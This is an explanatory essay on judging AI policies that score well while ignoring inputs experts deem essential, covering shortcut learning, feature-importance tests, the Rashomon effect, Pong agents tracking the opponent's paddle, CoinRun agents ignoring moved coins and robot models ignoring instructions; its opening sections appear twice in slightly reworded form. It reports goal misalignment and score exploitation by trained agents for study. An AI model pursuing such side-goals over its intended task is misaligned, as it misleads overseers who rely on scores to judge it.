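# Should overseers trust a successful AI policy that ignores inputs experts call essential?

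## What it means to ignore an input, and how to test for it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes does a task well while ignoring information that experts consider essential. Its overseers must then judge whether it relies on a coincidence that will disappear when conditions change or on something the experts missed, since a high score could result from either.

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, an answer or a recommendation. Most policies now come from training on data. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to train a policy further, deploy it, restrict it or overrule it. An essential input is information that experts in the field say a competent decision must take into account, though they may be wrong. A policy that succeeds without such an input may be using a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well on the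 available tests because of a regularity that does not hold where people will use the policy. Or it may be using a discovery, which is a way of succeeding that experts did not know or had rejected, and that still works without the test's accidental regularities.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would also have passed the first test, as would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.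 Testing on more pictures with the same layout could therefore never have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the solution people intended and the one the network learned, but they concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". So a policy is not wrong just because it departs from what its designers had in mind. In medicine, as they point out, people may want a system that improves on human performance.

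### Four situations that people call "ignoring"

Sometimes a model ignores an input because its designers chose not to supply it. If a model predicts loan repayment from only an applicant's address and age, testing the model can't show what income would have added to its predictions.

In other cases the policy receives the input, but changing it does not change the output. This is the plainest sense of "ignore", and it describes a single trained policy, since another policy trained by the same method on the same data may respond to the input.

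A policy can also get the same information from a proxy, a quantity that can stand in for another because the two usually vary together. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, though rats see colour poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. They also cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men even after applicants' names were removed, because it could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a lending algorithm that can use a US zip code to infer an applicant's social surroundings and so the likelihood of repayment. An agent that plays the video game Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball is also using a proxy.

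Finally, a policy may use an input only in rare cases. Suppose one patient in 200 has a certain allergy, and a prescribing policy changes the drug only for those patients. Shuffle the allergy records among all the patients and the prescription changes for about one in 100. An overseer who looks at the average will see a policy that hardly uses the allergy record, though for the allergic patients everything depends on it. (How many test cases it takes to notice depends on how rare the decisive cases are.)

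Proxies are often useful because of a confounder, a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both, so altering the tide would not brighten the sky. Yet the association is stable, and a policy that guessed brightness from the tide could keep working indefinitely. An overseer therefore cannot reject a policy merely because the input it uses does not cause the outcome. The overseer needs to judge whether the association will persist where the policy will be used.

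### Three tests

Let f be the trained policy, X_j the input in question, X_−j all the other inputs, and Y the correct outcome. The loss L is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and E is the average over cases.

The cheapest test scrambles one input of a trained model. The tester shuffles the values of X_j among the test cases, so that each case carries a value from some other case, and runs the same policy again. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such measurements, define the result, permutation importance, as

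$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where the tilde marks the shuffled input. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means that scrambling does no harm, and a value of 2 that it doubles the loss.

Another test retrains the model without the input and compares the new model with the old:

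$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out". Both LOCO and scrambling are ablation tests, which remove or scramble something and measure how much performance changes. But LOCO retrains the policy without the input, so it compares two policies. Fisher and colleagues therefore warn that it measures how well the training method can perform without the input, not how much either policy relies on it.

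The counterfactual test changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, summarises the outcome as a flip rate over N cases:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\big]$$

Here x′ is the case with the one feature altered, and the bold 1 counts the cases in which the decision changed. Meaningless edits to punctuation or single synonyms changed about 5% of decisions across 300 control pairs, so only a rate well above that is evidence that the policy uses the feature. Researchers mostly use such tests on features that should not matter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a food review, which should not change the predicted sentiment. With an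 essential input, the overseer instead hopes the output will change in the cases where experts say the answer changes.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose inputs A and B are each yes half the time and no half the time, and they agree in 99 of every 100 cases. The outcome always equals A. One policy copies B and another copies A.

| | Policy that copies B | Policy that copies A |
|---|---|---|
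| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 99% | 100% |
| Accuracy after scrambling A | 99% | 50% |
| Accuracy after retraining without A | 99% | 99% |
| Output changes when A alone changes | never | always |
| Accuracy where A and B disagree | 0% | 100% |

The policy that copies B fails every case in which A and B disagree, but neither scrambling A nor retraining without it lowers accuracy, so A looks dispensable on both tests. If training had found the perfect policy, retraining without A would have lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A test set made only of disagreements reveals the failure. So does the counterfactual test, provided the overseer knows that the answer should have changed along with A. How much the failure matters depends on what the disagreements are and how common they become. If A and B agreed in only 70 of 100 cases at a new site, accuracy there would be 70%.

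The 50% in the right-hand column should also be read with care. Shuffling A makes it disagree with B in half of all cases, but the two actually disagree in only one case in 100. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes the general problem. When two inputs move together, shuffling one creates combinations outside the training data, so a flexible model has to extrapolate, and an irrelevant input can appear important. One remedy that Burk and colleagues implement draws the replacement values from cases that resemble the original in their other inputs. If A is drawn only from cases with the same B, the performance drop for the policy that copies A shrinks from 50 percentage points to about two. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes further restrictions on shuffling and reports that they identify the truly important inputs far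 better than unrestricted shuffling does.

An input can score zero on the scrambling test and still carry information about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which one input sets the average of the outcome and another sets only how widely the outcome varies around that average. The best possible policy under squared-error scoring ignores the second input, but anyone who needed to know how far off a prediction might be would call it essential.

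Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that appear to influence a network's output, look quicker to use than any of these tests, but they are poor evidence that a policy relies on the parts they highlight. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures in a training set and 20% of the cat pictures. A drop in score showed that the resulting classifiers used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. But five popular mapping methods highlighted the watermark almost as strongly in classifiers for which it had carried no information, and even in classifiers that had never met it in training. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

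### Why equally accurate policies can rely on different inputs

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect" in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give differing accounts of one event. In his example, quoted in Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about how nature works. The effect arises because data constrain a model only where there are data. If two inputs nearly always agree, the data give almost no basis for choosing one over the other.

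Fisher and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They collect every model of a given type whose expected loss lies within a tolerance ε of a reference model, call the collection the Rashomon set R(ε), and report the lowest and highest reliance on an input that occur within it:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

This range is the model class reliance. If its lower end is high, every good model of that type must use the input. If its upper end is low, one can drop the input with little loss of performance. In the example above, with a tolerance of one percentage point and reliance measured as a difference, the range for A runs from 0 to 0.5. The experts' claim that A is essential is then false for scoring well on this data, but still true for the cases in which A and B disagree. I suspect many disputes between experts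 and model builders have this form.

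## What it means to ignore an input, and how to test for it

An AI system sometimes does a task well while ignoring information that experts consider essential. Its overseers must then judge whether it relies on a coincidence that will disappear when conditions change or on something the experts missed, because a high score is possible in either case.

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, an answer or a recommendation. Most policies now come from training on data. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to train a policy further, deploy it, restrict it or overrule it. An essential input is information that experts in the field say a competent decision must take into account, though the experts may be wrong. A policy that succeeds without such an input may be using a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on the available tests because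 of a regularity that does not hold where people will use the policy. It may instead be using a discovery, a way of succeeding that experts did not know or had rejected, and that still works without the accidental regularities of the test.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a widely used account of shortcuts, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have passed the first test, so more pictures with the same layout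 could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the solution people intended and the one the network learned, but they concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A policy that departs from its designers' intentions is not necessarily wrong. They point out that in medicine, people may want a system that improves on human performance.

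### Four situations that people call "ignoring"

Sometimes a model ignores an input because its designers chose not to supply it. If a model predicts loan repayment from only an applicant's address and age, testing the model can't show what information about income would have added.

In other cases, the policy receives the input, but changing it does not change the output. This is the plainest sense of "ignore", and it applies only to the particular trained policy, since another policy trained by the same method on the same data may respond to the input.

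A policy can also recover the same information from a proxy, a quantity that can stand in for another because the two usually vary together. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that ran a maze as if they could distinguish the colours of its walls, though rats see colour poorly; the rats were smelling the paint. They also cite an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men even after applicants' names were removed, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a US zip code, from which a lending algorithm can infer an applicant's social surroundings and so the likelihood of repayment. An agent that plays the video game Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball does something similar.

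Finally, a policy may use an input only in rare cases. Suppose one patient in 200 has a certain allergy, and a prescribing policy changes the drug only for those patients. Shuffle the allergy records among all the patients and the prescription changes for about one in 100. An overseer who looks at the average will see a policy that hardly uses the allergy record, though for the allergic patients everything depends on it. (How many test cases it takes to notice depends on how rare the decisive ones are.)

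A proxy is often useful because of a confounder, a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon influences both, so altering the tide would not brighten the sky. But the association probably reflects a stable fact of nature, and a policy that guessed brightness from the tide could keep working indefinitely. An overseer therefore cannot reject a policy merely because the input it uses does not cause the outcome, and must judge whether the association will persist where people will use the policy.

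### Three tests

Let $f$ be the trained policy, $X_j$ the input being tested, $X_{-j}$ the other inputs and $Y$ the correct outcome. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and $E$ is the average over cases.

The cheapest test scrambles one input of a trained model. The tester shuffles the values of $X_j$ among the test cases, so that each case carries a value from some other case, and runs the same policy again. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for such measurements, define the result, permutation importance, as

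$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where the tilde marks the shuffled input. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the ratio model reliance (MR). A value of 1 means that scrambling does no harm, and a value of 2 that it doubles the loss.

Another test retrains the model without the input and compares the new model with the old:

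$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out". Both LOCO and scrambling are ablation tests, which remove or scramble something and measure how much performance changes. But LOCO involves retraining, so it compares two different policies. Fisher and colleagues therefore warn that it measures how well the training method can perform without the input, rather than how much either policy relies on it.

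The counterfactual test changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, summarises the outcome as a flip rate over $N$ cases:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\big]$$

Here $x_i'$ is the case with the one feature altered, and the bold 1 counts the cases in which the decision changed. Trivial edits to punctuation or single synonyms flipped about 5% of decisions across 300 control pairs, so only a rate well above that is evidence that the policy uses the feature. Researchers often use such tests on features that ought not to matter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a remark about tasty food, which should not change the predicted sentiment.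 With an essential input, the overseer instead hopes the output will change in the cases where the experts say the answer does.

### An example with two inputs

Inputs A and B are each yes half the time and no otherwise, and they agree in 99 of 100 cases. The outcome always equals A. One policy copies B and another copies A.

| | Policy that copies B | Policy that copies A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 99% | 100% |
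| Accuracy after scrambling A | 99% | 50% |
| Accuracy after retraining without A | 99% | 99% |
| Output changes when A alone changes | never | always |
| Accuracy where A and B disagree | 0% | 100% |

Neither scrambling A nor retraining without A lowers the accuracy of the policy that copies B, so A looks dispensable. Yet the policy fails every case in which A and B disagree. Had training found the perfect policy, retraining without A would have lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A test set made only of disagreements exposes the problem, and so does the counterfactual test if the overseer knows that the answer should have changed along with A. How much the failure matters depends on what those cases are and how common they become. If A and B agreed in only 70 of 100 cases at a new site, the policy's accuracy there would be 70%.

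The 50% in the right-hand column also needs careful interpretation, because shuffling A makes it disagree with B in half of all cases, whereas in reality the two disagree in one case in 100. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this as a general defect of shuffling. When two inputs move together, shuffling one creates combinations that rarely or never occur in reality, so a flexible model has to produce answers where it had little or no training data. This can make an irrelevant input appear important. Burk and colleagues implement one remedy, which draws the replacement values from the range that is plausible given the other inputs. In the example, A would be drawn from cases with the same B, and the drop in performance for the policy that copies A would shrink from 50 percentage points to about two. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*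 (2026) proposes further restrictions of this kind and reports that they identify the truly important inputs far better than free shuffling.

An input can score zero on the scrambling test and still carry information about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where one input sets the average of the outcome and another sets only how widely the outcome varies around that average. Under squared-error scoring, the best possible policy ignores the second input, but anyone who needed to know how far wrong a prediction might be would call that input essential.

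Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that appear to influence a network's output, seem quicker than these tests but are poor evidence that a policy relies on what they highlight. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in a training set. The resulting classifiers did use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. But five popular mapping methods highlighted the watermark almost as strongly in classifiers for which it had carried no information, and even in classifiers trained on pictures without it. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

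### Why equally accurate policies can rely on different inputs

Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. In his example, quoted in Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about how nature works. This can easily happen with correlated inputs, because when two inputs nearly always match, the data gives almost no reason to choose one over the other.

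Fisher and colleagues turned the effect into a measurement. They collect every model of a given type whose expected loss lies within a tolerance ε of a reference model, call the collection the Rashomon set $R(\varepsilon)$, and report the lowest and highest reliance on an input that occur within it:

$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

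This range is the model class reliance. If its lower end is high, every good model of that type must use the input, and if its upper end is low, the input can be dropped with little loss in performance. In the example above, with a tolerance of one percentage point and reliance measured as a difference, the range for A starts at 0 and reaches at least 0.5. The experts are therefore wrong that A is essential for scoring well on this data, but right that it is essential in the cases where A and B disagree.

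Fisher and colleagues had no practical way to compute the range for neural networks, so researchers train many networks and compare them. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. Attribution methods suggested that networks of similar accuracy could give the same answer to the same case based on different features. Clark and colleagues fault methods of this kind, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

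Behaviour gives firmer evidence. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 policies to imitate the same expert driving a simulated taxi, which must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Only the random starting point of training differed. A check of every state the taxi could reach showed that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always completed the five required jobs. Gross and colleagues then took five policies that behaved identically but had different rankings of input importance, and lengthened the task. With seven jobs, the five succeeded with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. With nine, none ever succeeded. No test of their behaviour on the five-job task could have distinguished them. It is less clear whether the different rankings caused the different success rates, and Gross and colleagues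 leave that question to future work.

Rudin adds that the effect is strongest on noisy problems, where the inputs only partly determine the outcome, as when Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires in New York. It is weaker where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. On a noisy problem, then, one accurate policy that ignores an input experts call essential is weak evidence that the input is useless, because an equally accurate policy that uses it may well exist.

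### Inputs that help although they are unrelated to the outcome

Experts can also wrongly dismiss an input that a good policy needs. Suppose one microphone records a voice and a hum, and another records only the hum. The hum is unrelated to what the speaker says, so a model given only the second recording can do no better than chance at identifying the words. But a model given both recordings can subtract the hum from the first, leaving only the voice.

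Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable when it has no association with the outcome but helps prediction by removing noise from an input that does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The outcome $z$ is either −1 or 1. One input is $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise, and the other is $x_2 = \eta$. A policy that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ gets $z$ and is always right. Unlike a confounder, the suppressor influences only the other input, not the outcome.

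Scrambling $x_2$ ruins this policy, which correctly shows that the policy relies on it. It doesn't follow that $x_2$ predicts the outcome, or that the policy must have found a coincidence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular attribution methods consistently assign importance to suppressors, so an overseer can't tell from the maps and scores alone why a policy relies on an input. Ewald and colleagues give a starker example without any noise, in which the outcome is yes when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so an expert who checked inputs against the outcome one at a time would discard both.

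Clark and colleagues note that suppression often helps a model, while unstable confounding can hurt it in new settings. But a suppressor also depends on a stable pattern, since the subtraction works only while both microphones pick up the same hum.

### Competing definitions of a shortcut

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says that researchers generally use "shortcut" and its near-synonyms informally. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three approaches. Some researchers count any feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, others count any feature whose link to the outcome is not causal, and others count any feature that tiny deliberate alterations can overturn. The tide passes the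 first standard but fails the causal one.

Li and colleagues formally define a shortcut by comparing two features, α and β. For pairs of cases that differ in α but share β, $S_\alpha$ is how often the policy gives both cases the same output, minus how often both truly have the same outcome. $S_\beta$ is the same measure for pairs that differ in β but share α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if $S_\alpha$ is smaller than $S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is half the difference between them. For the policy that copies B, with B as α and A as β, $S_\alpha$ is −1 and $S_\beta$ is 1, so the bias is 1, the maximum. For the policy that copies A, the bias is 0. The definition handles this example well, but someone has to name the rival feature before calculating the bias.

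In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part provides information about the outcome beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it no longer does. A policy that relies on the spurious part is using a shortcut. This definition covers regularities that disappear in deployment, but it misses the policy that copies B, because the outcome always equals A and so B adds no information to A even in training.

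Their experiment shows how much such a regularity can raise a model's score on an ordinary test. They trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values while keeping their order does not change the right answer. The model's R², the share of variation in the outcome that its predictions account for, was 0.85 on the original problems but 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both, and an overseer who tested only on the original problems would have rejected it.

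## Game and robot policies that succeed without the ball or the instruction

In the video game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other side misses. Researchers often use Atari's version to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn a higher score. The agent controls the right paddle, and a fixed program controls the left. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that winning agents positioned their paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball, which most people would say a player has to watch.

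### How the opponent's paddle stood in for the ball

The opponent's program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The two heights had a Pearson (linear) correlation of 0.996 and a Spearman (rank-order) correlation of 0.995, out of a maximum of 1. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable guide.

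The agent scores only when the opponent misses the ball, so the opponent and the ball must sometimes be at different heights. But that happens at the opponent's end of the screen, when the agent has no shot to return.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the policy because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. A program first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as vertical distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm called VIPER copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree of yes-or-no comparisons. An overseer can follow the branch that led to any action. In Pong, the branch compared the heights of the two paddles.

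To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game. In one version, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agents fell to the level of random play although the ball was still visible. So did ordinary deep agents, which learn from screen pixels and have no readable tree. In another version, LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. This is the better counterfactual test because it leaves every object on the screen and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the approaching ball. With an invisible opponent, a network might fail merely because its training included no such images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also fell in LazyEnemy.

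The repair was simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that the agent could use. The resulting agents won ordinary Pong by an average of 17.5 points, against 17.2 for agents that had the full list, and they could also play against the invisible opponent. They did it by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. So an agent does not need to see the opponent to win, and since the earlier agents had won while largely ignoring the ball, it hardly needs to see the ball either. Either input is enough for a high score in ordinary Pong, but only the ball is enough when the two come apart. (The repair was easy because the agent received a list of named objects. A network that reads raw pixels has no such list to edit.)

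### Why the saliency maps disagreed

Before anyone changed the game, the saliency maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their deep agents would have given an overseer no cause for alarm. The maps marked the ball and both paddles as relevant.

An earlier study had produced a very different picture. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained a Pong agent that beat the programmed opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. To make a map, they blurred a small patch of the current frame and measured how much the agent's preferences among actions changed:

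$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the current frame blurred around the point $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of the network's scores for the possible actions. As the ball approached, blurring it made little difference to these scores, and the agent seemed to attend to almost nothing except its own paddle. The map centred on the ball only after the kill shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable game and had overfitted to this one opponent. Because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, the agent could carry out a precise series of actions without checking every frame.

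The two sets of maps came from different agents, so both could be accurate. But neither set establishes what information its agent used. The agent in the 2018 study had a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames and no longer needed to see the ball. Greydanus and colleagues found some sign of this. When they shrank the contents of the memory by 1%, the agent's preferences changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call that result preliminary because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

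The maps made by Delfosse and colleagues had a different weakness. A map can show that the opponent's paddle is important to an agent, but not whether the agent watches the paddle to decide where to aim or uses it to find the ball, because either kind of agent would respond if someone blurred the paddle.

Saliency maps work better when the misleading cue is somewhere that should have no influence. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent, with a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's move. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. All the agents played at or above the human level, and nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested. Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, another Atari game. Without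 maps, 48% thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the control agent. With maps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% chose the control agent.

An overseer has good reason to investigate when a map highlights a row of stray pixels, but a map that highlights the ball is weak reassurance, especially since the watermark experiment in the previous section showed that maps can also highlight things a network does not use.

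### Whether the policy was wrong in ordinary Pong

There is a reasonable case for the agent. The opponent's program makes it follow the ball in every game. If a shortcut is a rule based on a regularity that fails where people use the policy, then a policy that only ever plays this version of Pong is not using one. The agent also played well, scoring 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for a human tester and −20.7 for random play. And the ball's movement causes the opponent's paddle to move, whereas the tide and the brightness of the night do not cause each other, so the agent was in effect reading the paddle as a pilot reads an altimeter.

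The case against trusting the agent is that researchers treat a Pong score as evidence that a training method can produce agents that see a ball, judge its path and meet it, and here the score was poor evidence of that. Delfosse and colleagues therefore call the behaviour goal misalignment, meaning that the agent pursues a side-goal that matches the intended one in training but may not match it later. An opponent is also an unusual source of information, because its behaviour can change while the rules of the game stay the same. An overseer who approved the agent for matches against people because of its score would probably have been disappointed.

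Both sides can accept that the policy was adequate against the programmed opponent but inadequate for Pong in general, and that nobody could have learned of this inadequacy from more games against that opponent.

### Easier games that trained agents play worse

The same research group then asked how common such policies are. A drop in score on a harder game proves little, because the added difficulty alone could explain it, so Blüml and colleagues made most of their altered games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that endanger the player. They made these changes by overwriting values in the game's memory. For LazyEnemy, for example, they kept the opponent's height at its previous value whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

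They measured the effect as a performance change:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the player's scores in the original and the altered game, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of random play in each. Zero means no change, and −1 means that the player has lost its whole advantage over random play. Subtracting the random scores matters because an easier game can raise everyone's score.

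About 130 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong with the lazy opponent. The deep agents mostly did worse. Even those trained with IMPALA, which held up best of the deep agents, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games, though their average across the larger set of altered games stayed above the human level. Agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. The readable decision trees were the steadiest, losing less than 30% in nine games.

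Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their evidence shows that the agents depend on something the changes to the games removed, but it doesn't always show what. In Kangaroo, for example, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. An agent that has learned this will score badly once the monkeys are removed, but the fault lies in the scoring, since the agent hasn't overlooked anything the score rewarded. In Pong, the researchers had a decision tree that identified the cue before they altered the game. Without such a tree, a drop in score is a reason to look for a shortcut but doesn't identify it.

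Looking for shortcuts has become much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games as code that researchers can edit directly. They can, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, which the earlier method could not do. The team trained agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on altered versions, where scores again generally fell and seldom rose. A training run of 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so someone who suspects a shortcut can alter the game, retrain the agent and test it again within a working day.

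### Robot arms that reach for the old target

The Pong agent could no longer play when its cue disappeared. Other policies stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal. In the platform game CoinRun, training levels always placed the coin at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and still headed for the end of the level.

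Robot arms can make the same kind of mistake with instructions. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In many robot datasets, each scene appears repeatedly with the same task. A robot that completes the task may have followed the instruction, or it may have recognised the scene and copied the demonstrations recorded there.

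Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, separated the two by keeping the scene fixed and asking for a different object. For example, they changed an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket so that it asked for the milk. The new object was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in the models' training data. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The simulated tasks came from LIBERO-Object, one of four sets of ten tasks in the widely used LIBERO benchmark. With the original instructions, all four models succeeded at least 98% of the time.

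| Setting | Model | Went for new target | Completed new task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
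| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots grasped objects easily, but they mostly performed, skillfully, a task other than the one they were given. The results on real robots were about as bad as those in simulation, so the simulator did not cause the problem.

The defence of the Pong agent does not apply to these robots. The agent could get the information it needed from the opponent's paddle, but a robot can't tell from the scene what the user wants, because the user can want something else while the scene stays the same. The instruction is essential because the robot's purpose is to do what the user asks.

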